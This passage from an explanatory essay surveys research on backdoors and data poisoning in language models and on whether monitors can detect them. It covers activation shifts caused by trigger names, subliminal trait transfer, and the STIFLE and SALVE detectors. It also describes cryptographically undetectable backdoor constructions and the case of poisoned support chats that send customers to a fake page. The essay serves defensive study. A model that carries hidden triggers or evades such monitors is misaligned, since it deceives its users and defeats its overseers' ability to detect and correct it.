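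The support company would be less likely to make that mistake with the "cf" conversations. A model trained only on these conversations would probably send every customer to the fake page, because the test messages involve the same task as the training data. In the digit experiment, the patch also made the network read digits from 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, with or without clean data. Homeopathic poison looks harmless when it causes harm outside the task its examples teach.

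### What the whole run could still show

Monitoring the actual run has an advantage over auditing batches separately because the monitor observes the data mixture. Clarke and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the model's late-layer activations at the end of a prompt. For scale, telling the original model to answer in German moves them by 736 units.

| Training data | Shift with "Michael" | Shift with other names |
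| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | 230 | 194 |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 708 | 207 |

In the mixed model, the shift for "Michael" also pointed mostly in the direction that the German instruction produces (a cosine of 0.85). A company could therefore insert each name from its training data into ordinary questions and look for unusually large shifts. The team measured these shifts in two models to test its explanation and did not build a detector. The method would also miss any trigger that was not among the names tested.

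Other signals look less promising. The poisoned answers are ordinary-looking lists of numbers generated by a copy of the same model, so their loss is unlikely to stand out. In three models trained with five triggers each, the strongest directions of the weight change matched the directions for the five languages no better than random directions did. This counts against reading the backdoor directly from the weights. WeightWatch might still flag a triggered message, since it works without interpreting those directions, but nobody has tested it on such a model.

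Whether a test finds a backdoor can also depend on which checkpoint it examines. When Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of Gemma-3-4b-it, all nine runs learned the backdoor, but six later lost it completely, so a test of only the final model would have missed it in those six.

### Backdoors and natural features

One argument for the third premise is that an example can affect the weights only through its gradients. If poisoned conversations produced the same gradients as benign ones throughout training, they would have the same effect, so harmful data must differ from benign data in some way that changes the gradients.

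Khaddaj and colleagues accept that there is a difference but deny that it identifies an attack. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained classifier tended to classify any picture containing a hat as a cat. The altered pictures were plausible and correctly labelled, and a dataset could easily contain many cats in hats by chance. They argue that a trigger cannot be distinguished from any other feature without assumptions about the clean data or the attack. Activation clustering, for example, depends on the assumption that poisoned and clean examples lie apart inside the network.

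They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples that have a certain feature, after training on data that includes exactly k other examples with it. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the example's label. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. The assumption is that, at a chosen k, the trigger is stronger by some margin than every other feature found in the same number of examples. An effective backdoor gives some support for this. The output on triggered inputs must be low without poison and high with it, so it has to rise steeply somewhere in between.

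To estimate these strengths, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and fitted a linear model of how each training image affects the output on every other. They then searched for groups of images that strongly support one another. In eight attacks with 1.5 to 10% poison, the resulting scores had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.96. After they removed the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in one case) and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

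The assumption failed in one of the eight cases. Half of the data still contained so much poison that adding one more poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets fixed the problem.

The assumption does not resolve the case of the recalled part number, which could be as strong a feature as "cf". Khaddaj and colleagues would reply that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a detector to favour the planted one. That is right about the mechanism, since anyone who types the part number does get the recall page, but the company would still have to check who owns each page.

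The third premise is also weaker in practice than in principle. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) found that the defences of commercial fine-tuning services did not reliably prevent misuse.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

Subliminal learning seems at first to refute the third premise. In Cloud and colleagues' best-known experiment, a "teacher" model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" trained on them comes to prefer owls. Reading the lists does not reveal the preference, because they have nothing to do with owls. Misalignment can spread in the same way. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found the same effect with faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, in which a keyword search could find no sign of the trait.

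The transfer needs a teacher and student that share the same starting weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved that a single small enough training step on anything the teacher generates moves such a student towards the teacher. The data therefore contains a signal, but only a closely related model can learn from it. The third premise still holds if "measurably" includes measurements made with the model itself.

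Several methods from 2026 take such measurements. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, recover an unknown trait by comparing weight changes from several datasets that one teacher wrote. A trait that the teacher adds to everything should change the weights by a similar amount each time, while the skills needed for coding or summarising should vary. For any direction in the weights, they measure the inconsistency

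ρ = variance of the change across datasets / (mean change)²

Their method, STIFLE, multiplies the average weight change by the inverse of its covariance across datasets, which suppresses directions that vary from one dataset to another. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, using nine to find the trait's direction and the tenth to check it. Removing that direction eliminated the student's preference for its favourite animal without harming its performance on the task. Applying the edit too strongly made the model bring up the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a person could discover the trait without knowing what to look for.

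STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no trait, and it needs several datasets from the same suspect source. Egan and colleagues leave backdoors for future work. A backdoor that appears in only one of the datasets would break STIFLE's assumption of consistency across them.

Other methods need less data or produce more readable results:

- Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for a written prompt that would explain a dataset. Their method, SALVE, reliably found prompts that named the teacher's trait, in some cases even when the student had failed to learn it.
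- Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, identified the trait of nearly every student from the weights of that one student.
- *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that when researchers create the teacher's trait by adding a fixed vector to its activations, the gradients of its data correlate with that vector. An auditor could in principle use this to check data before training.

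These results are encouraging, but most of the traits are simple preferences that the student shows whenever someone asks. It is also unclear how widely the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues attribute it to LoRA in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Clarke and colleagues' nine runs without LoRA are evidence against that, although most of them did not keep the behaviour.

### From a measurable difference to a working monitor

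Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not necessarily follow. The defender may have too few examples to recognise the difference, as when the amount of poison is below the threshold at which clustering works. Or the difference may be present in the defender's data, but no computer could find it in a feasible amount of time.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker who does the training can plant an undetectable backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly.

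*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* first describes a backdoor that adds a digital signature check to any model. The check overrides the model's answer when part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the key, so nobody without it can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. The check isn't disguised in the weights, so someone who inspects them might notice it.

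The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with all the weights and training data. It applies to a small network of the form

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Honest training draws the vectors gᵢ at random, leaves them fixed, and fits only the weights wᵢ. The attacker instead draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden pattern. Because of this pattern, adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which flips the sign of every term in the sum and therefore the classifier's answer. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which much of modern cryptography relies. If those problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient detector, including Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, can work.

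The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. Repeating the training would therefore not expose the backdoor unless the client also controlled the source of the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, because the weights that this construction leaves fixed are trained in practical networks. They leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

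An attacker who slips conversations into the support company's data can do neither of these things. The company draws its own random numbers and computes its own weights, so the attacker can influence what the model learns only through the examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if m examples, labelled as triggered or not, are enough to train a backdoor into a model, a defender with m labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises the trigger about as well as the attacker's does. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

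Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers and a secret rule that determined which lists were triggers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's and defender's Qwen models both distinguished triggers from other lists with 91% accuracy. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both stayed near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The attacker's model had partly memorised its training lists but had not learned the rule.

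The theorem assumes that the attacker influences the model only through the labels, which excludes training inputs crafted to carry extra information about the secret. It also concerns recovering a trigger rule from known examples, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The support company has all 100 poisoned conversations but does not know which they are. Kaneko's result would help the company most after an incident, once it had collected some messages that produced the fake page.

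Neither theorem settles whether someone who can only add data could plant a backdoor that no efficient monitor would detect. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoning would probably be detectable, and cited Spectral Signatures as the reason. That evidence is weaker now than in 2022, because later tests found many attacks that Spectral Signatures misses. But no one has proved that every efficient detector must fail against poisoned data.
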